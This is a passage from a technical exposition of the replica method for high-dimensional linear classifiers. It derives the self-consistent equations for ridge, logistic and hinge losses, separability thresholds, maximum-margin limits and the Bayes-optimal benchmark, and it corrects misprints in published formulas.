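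$$J_k(\hat Q)=\mathbb E_{w^0}\int\prod_{a=1}^k dw^a\,e^{-\lambda (w^a)^2/2}\;\exp\Big(\sum_{a\le b}\hat Q_{ab}w^aw^b\Big).$$

Collecting the pieces, and leaving out factors that grow only like a power of $d$,

$$\mathbb E Z^k\simeq\int dQ\,d\hat Q\;\exp\left\{d\left[-\sum_{a\le b}Q_{ab}\hat Q_{ab}+\log J_k(\hat Q)+\alpha\log I_k(Q)\right]\right\}.$$

Every step so far is exact. The number of integration variables no longer depends on $d$, and the exponent is $d$ times the bracket, so for large $d$ one stationary point of the bracket determines the value of the integral.

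Step 5: assume that the replicas are alike. To find the stationary point for every $k$ at once, one has to guess its form. The copies enter the integral in exactly the same way, and the simplest guess is that the solution shares this symmetry. This is the *replica-symmetric ansatz*:

$$Q_{0a}=m,\qquad Q_{ab}=q\ \ (a\neq b),\qquad Q_{aa}=q+V,$$

with $Q_{00}=1$ for the teacher. The conjugates follow the same pattern:

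$$\hat Q_{0a}=\hat m,\qquad \hat Q_{ab}=\hat q\ \ (a\ne b),\qquad \hat Q_{aa}=-\tfrac12(\hat V-\hat q),$$

and $\hat Q_{00}=0$ when $k\to0$. The number $V$ is the difference between a copy's overlap with itself and its overlap with another copy, so it measures how widely the Gibbs measure spreads.

The ansatz can be false, as the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet shows. It is plausible here because the logistic and probit losses are convex, so the Gibbs measure has a single peak and two draws from it cannot fall into separate regions. It can fail with random labels and other models. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, tests the stability of the symmetric solution for random labels and also works out the next solution in Parisi's scheme, in which the overlaps between pairs of draws take two values.

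With the ansatz, both integrals simplify. In $I_k$, Gaussian scores with these covariances have an explicit construction. Draw one number $\omega\sim\mathcal N(0,q)$ that all the copies share, then give each copy its own independent deviation of variance $V$, so that

$$s^a=\omega+\sqrt V\,\zeta_a,\qquad u=\frac mq\,\omega+\sqrt{1-\frac{m^2}{q}}\;\zeta_0,$$

with all the $\zeta$ independent standard Gaussians. The covariances come out as $m$, $q$ and $q+V$, as they should. Given $\omega$, the copies are independent, and each contributes the same factor. Define

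$$Z_g(y,\omega,V)=\int P_g(y\mid z)\,\mathcal N(z\mid\omega,V)\,dz,\qquad Z_0(y,\omega_0,V_0)=\int P_0(y\mid u)\,\mathcal N(u\mid \omega_0,V_0)\,du .$$

Then

$$I_k=\mathbb E_{\omega}\sum_{y=\pm1}Z_0\!\left(y,\tfrac mq\omega,1-\tfrac{m^2}q\right)Z_g(y,\omega,V)^k .$$

For the noisy teacher, $Z_0(y,\omega_0,V_0)=\Phi\big(y\,\omega_0/\sqrt{V_0+\tau^2}\big)$.

In $J_k$ the exponent becomes $\hat m w^0S-\tfrac12\hat V\sum_a(w^a)^2+\tfrac12\hat q S^2$, where $S=\sum_a w^a$. Only the last term couples the copies. The identity $e^{\hat qS^2/2}=\mathbb E_\xi\,e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi S}$, with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian, makes it linear in $S$, so that the copies again separate:

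$$J_k=\mathbb E_{w^0,\xi}\left[\int dw\;e^{-\frac12(\lambda+\hat V)w^2+(\hat m w^0+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi)\,w}\right]^k .$$

Step 6 takes the number of replicas, $k$, to zero. Since $k$ now appears only as an exponent and as a coefficient, the formulas make sense for any real $k$. For small $k$, $\mathbb E X^k = 1+k\,\mathbb E\log X$ to first order. This is the replica identity again, now applied to one-dimensional integrals that can be computed numerically. The coupling term contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of replicas, which is $-k/2$ to first order. Dividing by $k$ then leaves a finite function of six variables.

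The replica trick makes two assumptions here. The first is that the formula for whole numbers $k$ continues to the correct function for small real $k$. Whole-number moments do not always determine that function, as the log-normal variable shows. When $\mu=0$ and $s=1$, multiplying the Gaussian density of $h$ by $1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi h)$ leaves every moment $\mathbb E Z^k$ with whole $k$ unchanged but moves $\mathbb E\log Z$ from 0 to $\pi e^{-2\pi^2}$, or about $8\times10^{-9}$.

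The second assumption is that the two limits can be exchanged. The free entropy needs $k\to0$ first and $d\to\infty$ afterwards, but the stationary-point argument takes $d\to\infty$ at fixed $k$. The order makes no difference for the log-normal variable with mean $d\mu$ and variance $ds^2$. It matters for the toy case in which $Z$ is $e^{-d}$ for a fraction $1/d$ of training sets and $e^{-2d}$ for the rest. At any fixed $k>0$, the rare sets dominate $\mathbb E Z^k$ once $d$ is large enough, so $\tfrac1{kd}\log\mathbb E Z^k$ tends to $-1$, and the limit is still $-1$ as $k\to0$. The correct value is $-2$. The exchange fails because the probability of the rare sets falls only as $1/d$. If it fell exponentially with $d$, their contribution would be negligible for small enough $k$ and large $d$.

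Aubin and colleagues write that these "are crucial points but are not rigorously justified". Mathematicians have since derived the same final formulas for the classifiers considered here by other methods.

Step 7: find the stationary point. The free entropy is

$$\phi=\operatorname*{extr}\left\{-m\hat m+\tfrac12\left(q\hat V+V\hat V-V\hat q\right)+\Psi_w(\hat m,\hat q,\hat V)+\alpha\,\Psi_y(m,q,V)\right\},$$

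with a prior term and a data term,

$$\Psi_w=\frac12\left[\frac{\hat m^2+\hat q}{\lambda+\hat V}-\log\frac{\lambda+\hat V}{2\pi}\right],\qquad
\Psi_y=\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\mathcal N(0,q)}\sum_{y=\pm1}Z_0\!\left(y,\tfrac mq\omega,1-\tfrac{m^2}q\right)\log Z_g(y,\omega,V).$$

The notation "extr" means the value at a point where all six partial derivatives vanish, which need not be a maximum. For $k<1$ the number of pairs is negative, which reverses the sign of some terms and turns maxima into minima.

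### The self-consistent equations

Setting the derivatives with respect to the three conjugates to zero gives the first half of the equations:

$$V=\frac1{\lambda+\hat V},\qquad m=\frac{\hat m}{\lambda+\hat V},\qquad q=\frac{\hat m^2+\hat q}{(\lambda+\hat V)^2}.$$

The other half needs the derivatives of $\Psi_y$. Two facts about Gaussians do the work. The derivative of an average $\mathbb E F(u,\omega)$ with respect to the covariance of $u$ and $\omega$ is $\mathbb E\,\partial_u\partial_\omega F$, and its derivative with respect to the variance of $\omega$ is $\tfrac12\mathbb E\,\partial_\omega^2F$. Write

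$$g(y,\omega,V)=\partial_\omega\log Z_g(y,\omega,V).$$

The result is the set of equations that Clarté and colleagues give in their paper on double descent, here for the plain linear model:

$$\hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\omega\sum_y Z_0\,\partial_\omega g,\qquad
\hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E_\omega\sum_y Z_0\,g^2,\qquad
\hat m=\alpha\,\mathbb E_\omega\sum_y \partial_{\omega_0} Z_0\;g .$$

In all three, $\omega\sim\mathcal N(0,q)$, the functions $g$ and $\partial_\omega g$ are evaluated at $(y,\omega,V)$, and $Z_0$ and its derivative are evaluated at $(y,\tfrac mq\omega,1-\tfrac{m^2}q)$. The derivative $\partial_{\omega_0}$ is with respect to the second argument of $Z_0$.

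A computer solves the equations by iteration. Start with a guess for $m$, $q$ and $V$, evaluate the three one-dimensional integrals to get the conjugates, use these to update $m$, $q$ and $V$, and repeat until nothing changes. The dimension $d$ appears nowhere, so the cost does not depend on the size of the classifier. (The successive values also follow the progress of AMP on a large data set, iteration by iteration.)

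### What the quantities mean

Each of the $n$ samples multiplies $Z$ by a factor, and the data term is the sum of the logarithms of these factors, divided by $d$. For a student trained on all the samples but one, the score on the remaining input is Gaussian with some mean $\omega$ and variance $V$, so the factor for that sample is $Z_g(y,\omega,V)$.

The function $g$ describes what happens when the student learns from that sample. Differentiating the Gaussian inside $Z_g$ shows that

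$$g(y,\omega,V)=\frac{\langle z\rangle_y-\omega}{V},$$

where $\langle z\rangle_y$ is the mean score after the label $y$ has been taken into account. Training on a sample therefore shifts the student's mean score on that sample by $Vg$, towards the label. Test scores are distributed like $\omega$, and training scores like $\omega+Vg$.

The conjugates describe the sum of all these pulls on a single weight. In the one-weight integral $J_k$, the total pull on weight $i$ is $\hat m w_{*i}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi_i$, a part proportional to the teacher's weight plus random noise. The curvature that resists the pull is $\lambda+\hat V$, which is the penalty plus a contribution from the data. The average weight of the student is the ratio:

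$$\langle w_i\rangle=\frac{\hat m\,w_{*i}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi_i}{\lambda+\hat V}.$$

Multiplying by $w_{*i}$ and averaging gives the equation for $m$, and squaring and averaging gives the equation for $q$. The cosine of the angle between student and teacher is $m/\sqrt q=\hat m/\sqrt{\hat m^2+\hat q}$, so the test error depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $\hat m^2/\hat q$. The penalty affects accuracy only indirectly, by changing $\hat m$ and $\hat q$.

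The formula for $\Psi_w$ also depends on the teacher's weights only through their mean square. Aubin and colleagues note with some surprise that a teacher whose weights are all $\pm1$ therefore gives the same results as a Gaussian teacher, as long as the student uses a squared-norm penalty. A student with a prior restricted to binary weights could exploit that structure.

A different prior changes only the one-weight integral. Replace $e^{-\lambda w^2/2}$ by any factor $P_w(w)$, let $f_w$ be the mean of $w$ in that integral as a function of the pull $b=\hat m w^0+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi$, and the first three equations become

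$$m=\mathbb E[w^0f_w],\qquad q=\mathbb E[f_w^2],\qquad V=\mathbb E[\partial_bf_w].$$

The calculation is nearly as easy for correlated inputs. If their covariance is $\Omega/d$, with $\operatorname{tr}\Omega=d$, the data term doesn't change and the overlaps become $w^a\cdot\Omega w^b/d$. The integral over the weights no longer factorizes over coordinates, but it is still Gaussian. The equation for $V$, for example, becomes $V=\tfrac1d\operatorname{tr}\,\Omega(\lambda+\hat V\Omega)^{-1}$.

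### Testing the equations on the square loss

Two of the steps rest on assumptions, but the result can be checked for the square loss $\ell(y,z)=\tfrac12(y-z)^2$, where the answer is available by other means. With this loss, the labels $\pm1$ are treated as numbers to fit, and the Gibbs measure is exactly Gaussian, with covariance $(\lambda I+X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the $n\times d$ matrix of inputs. The mean of that Gaussian is the ridge regression solution, which minimises the training risk, so at $\beta=1$ the overlaps $m$ and $q$ already describe the trained classifier.

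Here $Z_g$ is proportional to $e^{-(y-\omega)^2/2(1+V)}$ and $g=(y-\omega)/(1+V)$. All the integrals are elementary:

$$\hat V=\frac{\alpha}{1+V},\qquad \hat m=\frac{\alpha\kappa}{1+V},\qquad \hat q=\frac{\alpha\,(1-2\kappa m+q)}{(1+V)^2},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(1+\tau^2)}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average of the label times the teacher's score.

The equation $V=1/(\lambda+\alpha/(1+V))$ has no unknown other than $V$. Based on the exact covariance, $V$ should equal the average posterior variance of a weight, $\tfrac1d\operatorname{tr}(\lambda I+X^\top X)^{-1}$. The Marchenko-Pastur law of random matrix theory, which is proved rigorously without replicas, gives the same equation for this trace.

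The replica equations also give the correct overlap $m$ between the ridge solution and the teacher. Each label is $\kappa$ times the teacher's score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the input, so the overlap is $m=\kappa\cdot\tfrac1d\operatorname{tr}\big[X^\top X(\lambda I+X^\top X)^{-1}\big]=\kappa(1-\lambda V)$.

For numbers, take $\alpha=10$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. The quadratic equation $V^2+10V-1=0$ gives $V=\sqrt{26}-5=0.099$, and the rest follows:

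| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.099 |
| $\hat V$ | 9.10 |
| $\hat m$ | 6.49 |
| $\hat q$ | 4.47 |
| $m$ | 0.643 |
| $q$ | 0.457 |
| $m/\sqrt q$ | 0.951 |
| Test error | 0.176 |

Each average weight is $0.643\,w_{*i}+0.209\,\xi_i$. Learning from a sample moves that sample's score 9% of the way from $\omega$ to the label. Calculating $q$ directly from the Marchenko-Pastur law also gives 0.457. The test error of 0.176 is close to the 0.174 of logistic regression on the same problem, even though the square loss is an odd choice for binary labels.

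### Very little data, and two misprints

When $\alpha$ is small, the equations have a simple solution for any loss that treats the two labels symmetrically. In this limit $\omega$ is near zero for every sample and $g$ is $y$ times a constant $g_0$, so $\hat m\approx\alpha\kappa g_0$ and $\hat q\approx\alpha g_0^2$. The constant cancels from the cosine of the angle between the student and teacher vectors, which is about $\kappa\sqrt\alpha$ whatever the loss and the penalty. The same result can be derived without replicas. If every sample contributes with equal weight, the student's weight vector points along $\sum_\mu y^\mu x^\mu$, which is Hebb's rule, and a short calculation gives its overlaps. At $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$ the test error is about 0.44, a little better than guessing.

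This limit is a useful test for code that implements the published equations, because two of the equations in the paper on linear classification by Clarté and colleagues are misprinted. The paper's main theorem has $\hat m=\alpha\,\mathbb E[g]$, but this average is zero, because reversing the sign of an input reverses the teacher's score, the student's score and, on average, the label, which changes the sign of $g$. The student would then have no overlap with the teacher however much data it had. The appendix has the correct form, in which a derivative with respect to the teacher's score acts on $g$. That derivative acts through the label, which jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, so for numerical work it is easier to move it onto the smooth function $Z_0$, as in the equations above.

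The other misprint is in the equation for the Bayes-optimal overlap $q_{\rm bo}$, which reads $1/q_{\rm bo}=1+\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]$. With no data it gives $q_{\rm bo}=1$, a student that knows the teacher perfectly. The general equations show what it should be. For the Bayes-optimal classifier $P_g=P_0$ and $\lambda=1$, and the teacher is statistically one more replica, so $m=q$ and $V=1-q$. The sum of $Z_0$ over the two labels is 1 for every $\omega$, and differentiating that fact twice gives $\hat V=\hat q=\hat m$. The equation $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V)$ then becomes

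$$\frac{1}{1-q_{\rm bo}}=1+\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2].$$

With no data, $q_{\rm bo}=0$. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, numerical integration gives $q_{\rm bo}\approx0.915$, so the test error is $\tfrac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{0.915/1.25}=0.173$. The same paper reports this value for the Bayes-optimal classifier, so the mistake is in the printed formula and not in the results.

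## What do the equations say about empirical risk minimisation?

The six equations hold at any temperature, and a trained classifier corresponds to their limit $\beta\to\infty$.

### The limit of zero temperature

Near its minimum the training risk is a quadratic bowl with some Hessian $H$. At large $\beta$ the Gibbs measure is therefore close to a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}/\beta$, so the replica variance shrinks like $1/\beta$. Write it as $V/\beta$. The rescaled $V$ stays finite, and for a smooth loss it has a direct meaning:

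$$V=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}H^{-1},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_\mu \ell''(y^\mu,\hat w\cdot x^\mu)\,x^\mu (x^{\mu})^\top .$$

Anyone can compute $V$ from a fitted classifier. A large $V$ means that the training objective is flat around its minimum, so the training data constrain the weights only loosely.

The conjugates grow with $\beta$ too, $\hat V$ and $\hat m$ in proportion to $\beta$ and $\hat q$ in proportion to $\beta^2$. Once we divide out these factors, every power of $\beta$ cancels from the equations. Only the function $g$ changes. Its integral becomes

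$$Z_g=\int \frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi V/\beta}}\,\exp\left\{-\beta\left[\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right]\right\},$$

and for large $\beta$ the smallest value of the bracket dominates. So a one-dimensional minimisation replaces the integral. The smallest value is the *Moreau envelope* of the loss, and the point that attains it is the *proximal operator*:

$$\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)=\min_z\left[\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right],\qquad \mathcal P_V(y,\omega)=\arg\min_z\left[\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right].$$

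The rescaled $g$ is minus the slope of the envelope,

$$g(y,\omega,V)=-\partial_\omega\mathcal M_V=\frac{\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)-\omega}{V},$$

and for a differentiable loss this equals $-\ell'$ at the point $\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)$. With this $g$, the six equations of the previous section hold for ERM as they stand.

The free entropy, divided by $-\beta$, becomes the minimal training risk per weight. Eliminating the conjugates leaves a problem in three numbers:

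$$\min_{m,q}\ \max_{V>0}\ \left\{\frac{\lambda q}{2}-\frac{q-m^2}{2V}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)\right\}.$$

Aubin and colleagues arrive at the same expression by a different route, which is how they prove the result for convex losses.

### Training scores

The proximal operator gives the final score of a training example. The example's score under a student trained on all the others, $\omega$, is Gaussian with variance $q$. When the example is added to the training set, moving its score from $\omega$ to $z$ raises the risk on the rest of the data by $(z-\omega)^2/2V$ and changes the example's own loss to $\ell(y,z)$. The final score, $\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)$, minimises the sum of this increase and the loss.

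The three common losses take different steps. For $V=1$ and label $+1$:

| Guess $\omega$ | Square loss | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −2.11 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.05 | 3 |

The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is $\max(0,1-yz)$. It is zero for examples classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. The square loss lowers the score of 3 to 2, although the prediction was correct.

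The slope of the step also matters. Write $\mathcal P'$ for the derivative of $\mathcal P_V$ with respect to $\omega$, which is the share of a change in the guess that survives in the training score. The equations for $V$ and $\hat V$ combine into

$$n\,\mathbb E\left[1-\mathcal P'\right]=d\,(1-\lambda V).$$

The left-hand side is the effective degrees of freedom of the fit. Without a penalty, it equals $d$, the number of weights.

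### Least squares by hand

For the square loss the proximal step is $\mathcal P_V=(\omega+Vy)/(1+V)$, and $g$ is the same as at $\beta=1$. Now set $\lambda=0$ and take $\alpha>1$.

The first pair of equations is $V=1/\hat V$ and $\hat V=\alpha/(1+V)$. Together they give $\alpha V=1+V$, so

$$V=\frac1{\alpha-1},\qquad \hat V=\alpha-1 .$$

Next, $\hat m=\alpha\kappa/(1+V)=(\alpha-1)\kappa$, where $\kappa^2=2/(\pi(1+\tau^2))$ as before. Dividing by $\hat V$ gives $m=\kappa$, whatever the amount of data. The last equation is linear in $q$:

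$$q=\kappa^2+\frac{1-2\kappa^2+q}{\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\kappa^2+\frac{1-\kappa^2}{\alpha-1}.$$

The student's component along the teacher is always correct on average, and limited data causes error only through the second term of $q$. Classical theory would put $\alpha$ in the denominator of that term instead of $\alpha-1$. The difference is negligible at $\alpha=100$, but at $\alpha=2$ the term is twice its classical value.

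At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, $\kappa^2=0.509$ and $q=0.564$. The cosine of the angle between student and teacher is $0.714/0.751=0.950$, and the test error is 0.177.

The proximal step moves each score a fraction $V/(1+V)=1/\alpha$ of the way to its label. This fraction is the average leverage $d/n$ from textbook regression. After the step, a training example is misclassified only if $y\omega<-V$, which gives a training error of 12.3% here. This is below the oracle's 14.8%, while the test error is 17.7%.

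As $\alpha$ falls to 1, the classifier collapses (still at $\tau=0.5$):

| $\alpha$ | $V$ | Norm $\sqrt q$ | Cosine of the angle | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.950 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.898 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.280 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.585 | 0.325 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 2.33 | 0.307 | 0.412 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 7.04 | 0.101 | 0.471 |

At $\alpha=1$ there are as many weights as labels, so the student can fit every label exactly, but the data barely constrain some directions in weight space. Fitting the noise along those directions takes very large weights. These are much larger than the signal, so the test error reaches one half.

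Below $\alpha=1$ many weight vectors fit all the labels. A vanishing penalty selects the shortest, which has $m=\alpha\kappa$ and $q=\alpha(1-\alpha\kappa^2)/(1-\alpha)$. With less data, its test error goes down again, to 0.379 at $\alpha=0.5$. The resulting peak at $\alpha=1$ is the one in the literature on double descent, and Aubin and colleagues point out that physicists had described it by the early 1990s.

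A penalty removes the peak. For noiseless labels, Aubin and colleagues searched numerically for the best $\lambda$ and found about 0.5708 at every $\alpha$. The square-loss equations depend on the labels only through $\kappa$, so they are the same as if each label were $\kappa$ times the teacher's score plus independent noise of variance $1-\kappa^2$. The best ridge penalty for that linear model is the noise variance divided by the signal variance, or $(1-\kappa^2)/\kappa^2$, which equals $\pi/2-1\approx 0.5708$ for noiseless labels. At $\tau=0.5$ it is 0.963, and with that penalty the test error at $\alpha=1$ is 0.312, compared with 0.5 without a penalty.

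The formula for training scores also predicts how well a classifier memorises its training labels, which test error doesn't measure. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies training data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the noiseless teacher supplies the rest. The learner should both learn the teacher's rule and recall the random labels, as a language model has to learn both grammar and the capital of France. For the paper's baseline, a linear student trained by unpenalised least squares, $\kappa$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the probability of getting a random label wrong is $\Phi(-V/\sqrt q)$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=10$, the student breaks the rule on 12% of new inputs and gets 44% of the random labels wrong, hardly better than guessing.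 At $\alpha=2$ the two figures are 28% and 16%. Because a linear classifier has to trade generalisation against memorisation, Farné and colleagues go on to study models with more parameters.

### Logistic and hinge losses

The other two losses have no closed solution. The hinge loss at least has an explicit proximal step. The score moves by $V$ towards the label if $y\omega<1-V$, it stops exactly at the margin $yz=1$ if $1-V<y\omega<1$, and it stays put if $y\omega>1$. For the logistic loss the step is the solution of

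$$z=\omega+V\,y\,\sigma(-yz),$$

which is unique because the right-hand side decreases in $z$.

The following iteration solves for $m$, $q$ and $V$.

1. Start from any guess with $q>m^2$, for instance $m=0.5$, $q=1$, $V=1$.
2. On a grid of values of $\omega$, with $y=+1$, compute the proximal point $z(\omega)$. Newton's method or bisection between $\omega$ and $\omega+V$ will do. The label $-1$ contributes the same amount by symmetry.
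3. Compute three one-dimensional integrals over $\omega\sim\mathcal N(0,q)$. With $v^2=1-m^2/q+\tau^2$ and $p=\Phi\big(m\omega/(qv)\big)$, the teacher's probability of label $+1$ given $\omega$, they are

$$\hat V=2\alpha\,\mathbb E_\omega\!\left[p\,\frac{\ell''(z)}{1+V\ell''(z)}\right],\quad
\hat q=2\alpha\,\mathbb E_\omega\!\left[p\,\sigma(-z)^2\right],\quad
\hat m=\frac{2\alpha}{v}\,\mathbb E_\omega\!\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{m\omega}{qv}\right)\sigma(-z)\right].$$

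4. Set $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V)$, $m=V\hat m$ and $q=m^2+V^2\hat q$.
5. Average each new value with the old one and return to step 2.

The averaging in step 5, called damping, helps when the values overshoot and oscillate. It changes the path of the iteration but not the fixed point. Aubin and colleagues write that the numerical solution "posed no problem", which is fair for moderate settings, but problems arise at extreme ones.

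The most common mistake is to stop iterating too early. For unpenalised least squares, each undamped iteration shrinks the remaining error in $V$ by a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=10$ a few iterations are enough. At $\alpha=1.01$ it takes about 700 to gain three digits, and the distance to the solution is a hundred times the size of the last step, so stopping when the values barely change will leave them far from the solution. Logistic regression has the same problem near the separability threshold, described below.

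With noiseless labels and a lot of data, $v$ becomes tiny and $p$ turns into a step, which a fixed integration grid misses. For the hinge loss, $\partial_\omega g$ is $-1/V$ between the two kinks and zero elsewhere, so the integrals should be split at $y\omega=1-V$ and $y\omega=1$. If the label rule is symmetric, $m=0$ is always a fixed point. Aubin and colleagues tried labels that depend only on the size of the teacher's score, and there logistic regression stays at $m=0$, with 50% error. Their supplement has two misprints. It omits the square in the second derivative of the logistic loss, which is $1/(4\cosh^2(z/2))$, and its list of six equations gives the loss function the conjugate of $V$ as an argument instead of $V$ itself (their $\Sigma$).

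Two tricks make life easier. One is to integrate over $z$ instead of $\omega$. Since $\omega=z-V\sigma(-z)$ is explicit and $d\omega=(1+V\ell''(z))\,dz$, nobody has to solve for the proximal point at all. The other is an independent check. At the minimum the risk has zero slope along $\hat w$ itself, so a correct solution satisfies

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[yz\,\sigma(-yz)\right]=\lambda q .$$

Solving the equations for logistic regression with a vanishing penalty, at $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, gives the second row below.

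| Loss | $V$ | $m$ | Norm $\sqrt q$ | Cosine | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.950 | 0.123 | 0.177 |
| Logistic | 1.52 | 4.42 | 4.63 | 0.955 | 0.116 | 0.174 |

The test error agrees with the value Clarté and colleagues report. The norm is well above the 2.7 that would calibrate this student at a confidence of 0.75, so the classifier is strongly overconfident. $V$ gives a rough sense of how much it overfits. If training on the other examples alone would put an example at even odds, including it in training gives it a score of 0.55 in favour of its own label, which corresponds to a reported probability of 0.635.

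### Bias and variance in statisticians' notation

Written out for a single weight, the logistic solution is

$$\hat w_i\approx 4.42\,w_{*i}+1.38\,\xi_i,$$

with $\xi_i$ a standard Gaussian and $1.38=\sqrt{q-m^2}$. With infinite data per weight the same classifier would converge to $3.53\,w_{*i}$ with no noise. Limited data therefore do two separate things to the weights. They add scatter, and they stretch the part that points along the teacher by 25%. More averaging over training sets would not remove the stretch.

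This is the effect that Sur and Candès found in their logistic regression with five samples per weight. Their theory has three unknowns, which solve three equations: a bias factor, a standard deviation and a third parameter with no obvious meaning. In the notation used here the bias factor is $m$ (for a teacher with logistic labels, where infinite data give $m=1$), the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q-m^2}$ up to the units of the inputs, and the third parameter is $V$. Their third equation is

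$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1{1+V\ell''(z)}\right]=1-\frac dn,$$

which is the degrees-of-freedom identity above with $\lambda=0$. So the oversized, scattered weights in their experiment come out of the same calculation as the table.

### When there is no minimiser

The three-number problem above also gives the threshold of Candès and Sur, the value of $\alpha$ below which the training classes are separable and the unpenalised logistic estimate does not exist.

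Suppose the student must give every training example a score with $yz\ge1$. An example whose guess falls short needs a correction of $1-y\omega$, and the others need none. Write $\delta^2=q-m^2$ for the student's variance off the teacher's direction. At the fixed point of the equations, $\delta^2$ equals $\alpha$ times the mean squared correction. This acts as a budget, and in the limit $\lambda\to0$ the training loss can vanish only if

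$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[(1-y\omega)_+^2\right]\le\delta^2,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if positive and zero otherwise. The guess is $\omega=mu+\delta g$, with $u$ the teacher's score and $g$ now an independent standard Gaussian variable. If long weight vectors are allowed, the 1 becomes negligible and only the ratio $t=m/\delta$ matters. Some student meets the condition when $\alpha$ is below

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\min_t\ \mathbb E\left[(g-t\,yu)_+^2\right]} .$$

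Candès and Sur proved this formula for logistic labels. Other label curves change only the distribution of $yu$.

At the threshold, the test error is exactly $d/n$. The derivative vanishes at the best $t$, and integration by parts then turns the minimum into the probability that $g>t\,yu$, which is the student's test error. The proximal picture explains this result. The norm diverges as the threshold is approached, and on that scale each example that the rest of the data would misclassify is pinned to the decision boundary. Each pinned example uses one of the $d$ degrees of freedom, so $d$ of the $n$ examples are pinned.

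Evaluating the formula numerically for the noisy teacher gives:

| Noise $\tau$ | Labels flipped | $\alpha_c$ | Test error at $\alpha_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | infinite | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 4.14 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.70 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 35.2% | 2.19 | 0.456 |
| infinite | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |

The last row is Cover's count for random labels. In the first row the teacher separates the data, so the unpenalised logistic estimate does not exist for any number of samples. Clarté and colleagues put the threshold for $\tau=2$ at about 2.4, slightly above the 2.19 in the table. They show it on a plot of the calibration error, which is already close to its final value when the norm is large but still finite, so the curve probably flattens before the true threshold.

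### The maximum-margin limit

Below $\alpha_c$ the norm of the weights diverges as the penalty vanishes, but their direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which makes the smallest margin $yz$ as large as possible at a fixed norm. When all training examples are on the right side and the weights are long, the logistic loss of an example is close to $e^{-yz}$, so the example with the smallest margin dominates the sum as the weights lengthen. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie proved that the hinge loss gives the same limiting direction. With the hinge loss, the norm stays finite, and the weights converge to the shortest vector that gives every example $yz\ge1$.

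For the overlaps, this means minimising $q$ subject to the budget condition above. Only the examples with $y\omega<1$, the support vectors, receive a correction, which moves them exactly onto the margin. The degrees-of-freedom identity gives their number as $d(1-\lambda V)$, where $\lambda V$ has a finite limit because $V$ grows like $1/\lambda$. This number is smaller than the number of weights, $d$, and reaches it at the threshold.

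With noiseless labels the data are separable at every $\alpha$, so the limit can be studied for large samples. Aubin and colleagues find that the norm grows almost exactly in proportion to $\alpha$ and that the test error falls like $0.50/\alpha$. For least squares, the closed formulas give $0.24/\sqrt\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$ the errors are 0.5% and 2.4% respectively. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on examples near the boundary, and these lie closer to it as the data grow. The least-squares classifier depends on every example, including those far out on the correct side, which carry little information about where the boundary is.

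## What is the best possible classifier, and how close does training get?

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the benchmark for the maximum-margin classifier's error of $0.50/\alpha$. The equations for the Bayes-optimal classifier are simpler than those for ERM, because a sample from the true posterior is statistically interchangeable with the teacher.

### The Nishimori identity

Suppose chance draws a teacher $w_*$ and then a training set $\mathcal D$. Drawing in the opposite order gives the same joint distribution: first $\mathcal D$, then $w_*$ from the posterior $P(w_*\mid\mathcal D)$. Now draw one more weight vector $w$ from the same posterior. The pairs $(w_*,\mathcal D)$ and $(w,\mathcal D)$ have the same distribution, so for any function $F$

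$$\mathbb E\,F(w_*,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E\,F(w,\mathcal D).$$

This is just Bayes' rule, and it holds in any dimension as long as the posterior uses the true prior and the true noise level. Physicists call it the Nishimori identity, after Hidetoshi Nishimori, who published related results for magnets in 1980.

Different choices of $F$ give the relations between the overlaps. Let $\hat w_{\rm bo}$ be the posterior mean.

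- With $F=w\cdot\hat w_{\rm bo}/d$, the left side is the posterior mean's overlap with the teacher and the right side is its squared norm divided by $d$. Hence $m=q$.
- With $F=\lVert w\rVert^2/d$, the left side is 1 and the right side is $q+V$. Hence $V=1-q$.
- With $F=w\cdot\hat w_{\rm erm}/d$, the identity shows that the ERM student has the same overlap with the posterior mean as with the teacher.

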